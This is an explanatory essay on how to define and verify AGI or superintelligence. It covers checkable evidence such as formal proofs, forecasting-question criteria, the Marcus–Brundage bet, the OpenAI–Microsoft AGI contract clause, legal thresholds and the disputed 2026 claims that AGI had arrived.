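Even if testers could run the human comparison, somebody would have to decide which side did better. This is already a problem for the 95% win rate in the Strong Turing Test, which involves judging single answers, and a ten-year research programme is far harder to assess. Experts can also mistake superior work for bad work. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo played a move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. It turned out to be one of the best moves of the match, which AlphaGo won. The commentators could correct their judgment because a Go game ends with a clear winner.

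Much important work also has a result, but it comes late. A company's strategy may take ten years to succeed or fail, and luck also affects the outcome. A judge who waited for such results might not declare a system superintelligent until ten years after it became so.

AI judges don't yet remove the difficulty. Newsroom America describes two tasks from METR's November update that depend on judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models had risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". METR's researchers could assess these designs because they design such tests themselves, but they would be less reliable judges of a design based on ideas no person had yet understood.

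### Evidence a computer can check

Some work is much easier to check than to produce. A small program can check every step of a proof written in the proof language Lean. It does this mechanically, so it can verify a proof that no person understands. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the intended problem, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten open mathematical problems, including one posed by 1999. Huxiu reports that the company published 249 pages of manuscripts along with formal proofs. Software can check whether a formal proof is correct, but not whether the result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems, then withdrew the post after the mathematician who kept the list of problems explained that the model had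 found solutions in existing papers.

A computer can also check some work outside mathematics. Genewein and colleagues cite a port of Bun, a 500,000-line program, to another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Running a program's tests shows whether a port works, and a successful attack proves that a flaw is real. Either job could occupy a team of people for a long time.

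These achievements are strong evidence of ability at particular tasks, but they don't show how many people the systems outperformed. A problem can stay open for decades because few people work on it. Computer scientists relied on the exponential time hypothesis for about 25 years, but most of them believed it, so probably few spent years trying to refute it. Announcements of solved problems also rarely include the number of problems the model failed to solve.

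A list fixed in advance would make the comparison fairer. Suppose mathematicians choose 100 open problems, record how much effort people have already put into each, and find an older list of similar difficulty from which the profession solved eight in ten years. A system that solved 40 of the new problems in one year would have outperformed a real research community in a tenth of the time. That conclusion would depend on whether the lists were equally hard, and it would apply only to mathematics.

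This kind of evidence is also biased toward fields where AI is likely to be furthest ahead. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, has driven progress in coding and mathematics because computers can check the answers. The checks that let a judge verify superhuman work also let developers train models to do it. Success in such fields is much weaker evidence that AI can choose a research direction or run a country.

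## Using a criterion to settle bets, contracts and public claims

When money or a legal duty depends on a criterion, somebody has to decide by a certain date, with whatever evidence exists, whether it has been met. Whoever stands to lose will look for gaps in the wording. A researcher can leave open whether a system that proves theorems but forgets phone numbers is generally intelligent, but the two sides of a bet need an answer to settle who pays.

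### Four tests in one question

The forecasting website Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will be publicly known. To count, a single system has to pass four tests that the question's author considered easy for a typical college-educated person.

| Test | What the system must do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | The contest no longer exists |
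| Winograd test | Answer at least 90% of the questions correctly | None |
| SAT mathematics | Match the 75th percentile of students, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Companies rarely disclose their training data |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game | Explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play, seeing only the screen | Few developers have a reason to try |

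To answer a Winograd question, a reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. A language model reached 90% on the original set of these questions in 2019. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, above the roughly 600 that the Metaculus question required. Language models therefore showed two of the four abilities years ago, though GPT-4 may not have met the rule about training data.

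The system must also be "unified" enough to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe what it sees while playing the game. Otherwise a developer could bundle four specialised programs to meet the criterion. Researchers at Uber built a program that solved the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2018, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play and could not read exam questions.

Because one system has to pass all four tests, the question resolves on the latest of the four dates. If each test independently has a 90% chance of being passed by the end of 2027, the chance that all four are passed by then is 66% (0.9⁴). If each has a 50% chance, the combined chance is 6%. Abilities aren't independent, since a better model tends to do better at most things, but the remaining obstacles on this list have little to do with ability or with each other. Somebody has to organise a contest,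 and a company has to show what it kept out of its training data. A single unusual condition can therefore delay resolution long after everyone agrees that the system is capable enough.

The Loebner Prize is the clearest example. Hugh Loebner started the contest in 1991. The most human-like program each year won a bronze medal. The silver was for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person in a text conversation, and no program ever won it. Loebner died in 2016, the organisers replaced the judges' interviews with a public vote in 2019, and the contest then stopped. Metaculus has therefore had to decide what would have won the silver. Its staff looked at old transcripts and saw that judges had asked the chatbots Winograd questions. They concluded that judges in an equivalent test must be reasonably well informed and try to expose the machine, so GPT-4.5's success with student judges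 who made small talk doesn't count.

People have disagreed about which condition will be met last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it will be the Turing test, because only that condition involves an opponent who can adapt to the system's weaknesses. For instance, a judge could ask for something that a commercial model's rules forbid but most people would happily type. On the play-money prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on "no" because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. The SAT rule could be the last to be met, since a leading model has very probably seen more than ten SAT papers.

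When that market opened, the Metaculus forecast was 18 October 2025. That date has passed, and nobody seems to have published a Turing test in which informed judges do their best to expose the machine, so a result required to resolve the question is still missing. A model that learns the games in ARC-AGI-3 as efficiently as people do might well manage an Atari game from 1984, but somebody would have to run that test too.

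The market's creator had tried to avoid waiting for formal tests by adding a criterion that industry experts should agree that weak AGI had been achieved. Another trader refused to bet on those terms, saying that industry experts are biased. The objection seems fair, but removing the experts brings back the problem of finding someone to run each test.

A more forgiving rule requires most of the conditions instead of all of them. In 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet on ten tasks, and AGI Society reports that they treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality. A system with an independent 80% chance of completing each task would complete all ten 11% of the time and at least eight 68% of the time.

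Requiring only eight of the ten tasks keeps two odd ones from deciding the bet, but the list has three: writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. A system that could do everything else on the list would finish with seven and fail, although hardly any human could do even one of those three. The list works for a bet about how far AI will get by the end of 2027, but as a criterion for AGI it would wrongly fail some systems.

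*On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum discussion, quotes Marcus as writing after Astra's release that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. One task is to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check. Astra had done this with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but the bet concerns arbitrary proofs, so judges would have to decide how many examples are enough.

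### A contract that depended on AGI

Far more money depended on the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the agreement through the companies' statements. In 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

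OpenAI's charter already defined AGI by economically valuable work, but that definition was a poor basis for a contract. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone could test a system against it without deploying the system, and what would happen if legal or ethical concerns slowed the system's use. A court might have had to estimate how many jobs a system could do if employers were free to use it.

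The technology publication The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an additional condition, so the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work. On that account, the clause required all its conditions to be met, like the Metaculus question. The profit condition was the oddest part, as OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

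Profit is much easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a bad substitute. Saudi Aramco made a profit of more than $100 billion in 2022 by selling oil. Requiring superior work as well would exclude an oil company, but a brilliant system would still fail the test if its owner gave it away and earned nothing. The reported wording also referred to the *ability* to generate profits. If that allowed OpenAI to declare AGI before it had earned the money, the parties would have had to argue over a forecast, losing most of the precision that a profit threshold offers.

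The number makes more sense as protection for investors, who would get their agreed return before losing their rights. The companies called that point "AGI", using the language of OpenAI's mission for what was largely a limit on payments.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. This reduced OpenAI's power to declare AGI when it suited the company, but the panel would still need a standard to apply. In February 2026 the companies announced that the contractual definition was unchanged but didn't publish it, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the panel would rely on profits, performance across jobs or its own judgement.

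The panel never had to give a verdict. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though it is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. The payments now depend on a date and a sum of money, which both sides can check without agreeing on what counts as AGI.

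OpenAI gave greater predictability as one reason for the change. The two companies had excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, and they still chose fixed dates over a definition of AGI. This suggests that such a definition is hard to write into a contract, but it doesn't prove that it's impossible. The companies were also renegotiating other terms, including OpenAI's freedom to sell through rival cloud providers, and they had never published a careful criterion that then failed.

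### Definitions in law

Legislators have an extra difficulty because a law may have to apply before the system exists. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

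That wording is clear enough for a public appeal, and it specifies whom the system must outperform. A court would still have to decide what "significantly" and "essentially" mean and how much time and computing power the system may use. Regulators also couldn't test whether a system outperforms everyone until a company had built it, which is what the ban was supposed to prevent.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) partly avoids this by using computing power as a stand-in for ability. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", which brings additional legal duties, if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company can estimate that figure before training starts. But as developers find more efficient methods, a model below the threshold may be able to do what once required a model above it. The Act therefore lets the European Commission classify models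 below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and lets companies argue that a model above it does not.

### Two announcements without a test

When Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era on 3 September 2026, one of them asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. According to a press report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Tech Trenches, a personal blog, counts 129 days between the amended contract and this remark, and adds that the order of events doesn't reveal anyone's motive. The order does show that the remark carried little financial risk, whereas a formal declaration a year earlier could have put billions of dollars in dispute.

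According to Fried, Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that OpenAI had expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He now thinks that the previous model, Astra or the next one will cross "most people's AGI threshold".

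A polling company could test that last claim by letting a random sample of adults use each model for a week, asking them whether it is AGI, and recording the first model for which more than half say yes. The result would show how people use the term, so a good advertising campaign could change it without any change in the model.

Brockman's colleagues were no more precise. Huxiu found that three OpenAI executives gave three different answers about progress: AGI by the end of the year, 80% of the way there, and Brockman's spiritual concept. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and denied that declaring it would have any significance, but he also suggested it was "sort of" here.

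On 6 September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted "AGI has arrived." Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang also had a commercial interest in the claim, because OpenAI trains its models on chips it buys from Nvidia. His claim could still be true, but nobody could check it because he didn't name a test.

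Four days later, AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, tried to supply the missing tests by comparing Astra's results with proposals going back to Turing. Several of them had received little attention in the debate over Astra:

- The *Lovelace Test* requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it.
- The *Piaget-MacGyver Room* presents a machine with a room of objects and problems to solve using them.
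- The *Robot Student Test* requires a robot to enrol at a university, take the same classes as everyone else and earn a degree.

The comparison also covers Nilsson's employment test, the coffee test, the anytime intelligence test, DeepMind's levels, newer benchmarks and the Marcus–Brundage tasks.

The table shows how uneven the evidence about Astra was. Astra had strong results on mathematics and unfamiliar games. OpenAI also reported scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, the table has no results from Astra and refers to evidence from earlier GPT models. AGI Society also notes that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

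Evidence that an earlier model could pass a test reasonably suggests that a later one could too, since new models usually keep old abilities. This inference is weaker for the Turing test than for most other tests, because GPT-4.5 passed with a particular persona and developers may since have trained their models to be more open about being machines. A missing result doesn't show that a model would fail. Nobody has enrolled Astra at a university, and a software model couldn't attend in person, so we can't tell from the Robot Student Test whether it could do the coursework.

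Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, its own collection of professional tasks, in either its announcement or its safety documentation. This omission is harder to excuse because GDPval comes closest of all the company's tests to the charter's definition, and OpenAI could easily have run it and published the result when it announced the AGI era. Still, a high score wouldn't have shown that Astra could do whole jobs, and the lack of a score doesn't show that Astra did badly.

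Writing a criterion down in advance may not be enough to settle a claim. Forrester, a research and consulting firm, argues that Astra meets a definition it published in August 2025, and it accuses others of changing their criteria. The definition covers software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. But Forrester also described a first stage, "competent AGI", that works within a specific domain under close supervision. A system could reach this stage without being autonomous or working across domains, which is most of what the main definition requires. Forrester also did the grading itself, relied heavily on a single benchmark, and admitted that collaboration was weak and that Astra loses what it learns when a session ends.

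Forrester's charge against Marcus is only partly fair. Forrester describes him as helping to develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and then shifting to the ten tasks in his bet, but he made the bet in 2024, before that definition came out in 2025. Both standards existed before Astra, so he didn't invent a harder one in response to it. However, he could cite whichever of the two the latest model was further from meeting.

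People have different thresholds for AGI in mind, so they can keep arguing about whether it has arrived long after AI has met the definition that many of them started with. Huxiu concludes from the dispute that AGI hasn't arrived, reasoning that people would have stopped arguing if AI had really crossed the threshold. That would follow only if everyone had the same threshold in mind.

### Whether to draw a sharp line

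Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that a vague definition of AGI is harmless while AGI is far away but starts to matter when it arrives. For example, the two forecasters expect the same future but define AGI by different milestones, one in 2028 and the other in 2035. In 1990, AGI would have been 38 years away by one definition and 45 by the other, and hardly anyone would have planned differently. In late 2026, it is about two years away by one and nine by the other. A government deciding whether to write emergency rules this year would want to know which milestone a forecaster means.

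*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to assess definitions of AGI by how well they could settle a public dispute. Aguilera Briones takes this approach because people may never agree on one definition, since "intelligence" is partly a term of praise and people value different abilities. The paper scores definitions on five criteria and audits who wrote each one, who profits from it, who may revise it, who certifies the result, and whether outsiders can verify that result.

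Aguilera Briones tried the method on the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence came from sources published in 2024 and 2025.

| Kind of definition | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Could be certified |
| Levels of breadth and performance | Not certified |
| Abilities from human psychology | Not certified |
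| Efficiency in learning new skills | Not certified |
| Economic work | Undecided without evidence that AI was replacing labour |
| Rejection of a yes-or-no answer | No verdict |

The table shows how people could look at the same systems and reach opposite conclusions. Some of its verdicts may already be out of date. The paper's evidence on learning efficiency included a top competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and leading models now score above 90%. The old score would be easy to replace because the framework records the evidence for each verdict.

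The audit is the more original part. Applying it to the Microsoft contract would show that the two companies wrote the definition, that both stood to gain or lose from the verdict, and that an outside panel had the power to certify the verdict for only six months before the companies removed the trigger. A country that had tied a law to that definition would have had no say in these decisions. Aguilera Briones argues that governments need to be able to challenge and revise definitions they import from companies.

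One person chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. Until other people score the same definitions and get similar results, the method might only move the disagreement from "Is this AGI?" to "Is this a good definition?" That could still be progress, because people can settle the second question before anyone knows which system will benefit from the answer.

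Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that better definitions would solve the problem. They see disagreement about AGI as a sign that people want different things, and worry that a definition presented as purely technical hides this. They think the Legg-Hutter score is one measure that does so. Rebecca Johnson, who researches AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, sees the same weakness in the charter's definition. In Information Age, she asks why economic value should set the threshold, since that gives paid work priority over care and ethical judgement.

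A defender of sharp criteria can accept all this and reply that vague claims hide values even better. Johnson can see what "most economically valuable work" leaves out, whereas she would have had much less to criticise in a claim like "AGI has arrived."

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues extend their objection to score-chasing even to ARC, which was meant to encourage new approaches. The response to ARC-AGI-3 partly supports them, since companies and contestants soon built harnesses for it. But the test also gave outsiders a way to check companies' claims, and ARC Prize used its own result to explain why Astra's score did not make it AGI. Keeping some tests private and replacing them often reduces the harm from score-chasing while still letting outsiders check claims.

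They want researchers to pursue several specific goals instead of one called AGI, but specific goals need clear tests too, so their position is closer to the other side's than it first appears. Their case is strongest against using a single threshold for every purpose. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, similarly told Information Age that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test. He still made a prediction that anyone could check, promising to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

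Chen and his colleagues, who reject any exact threshold, think the evidence, taken together, already shows general intelligence in AI. The excerpt in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* cites GPT-4.5's 73% in the Turing test, mathematics medals, work with mathematicians on proofs, and scientific hypotheses that experiments confirmed.

Accumulated evidence is enough in clear cases, and AI may soon be one, but it doesn't help parties to a contract who disagree now. Aguilera Briones would add that people defend opposite verdicts with much the same evidence, so more evidence may not resolve the disagreement. Chen and his colleagues could fairly answer that a contract should name the ability that matters to the parties and leave "general intelligence" to ordinary judgement. OpenAI and Microsoft went further and named only dates and amounts.

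A contract can also make each threshold matter less by setting several, each with a smaller consequence. Suppose a company pays $1 billion a year for a licence until AI can do eight of ten listed jobs. A disagreement over the eighth job then affects the full $1 billion a year. If the payment instead falls by $100 million for each job AI learns to do, the same disagreement affects only $100 million a year. Each job still needs a clear test, but a dispute over one no longer delays a decision on the rest.
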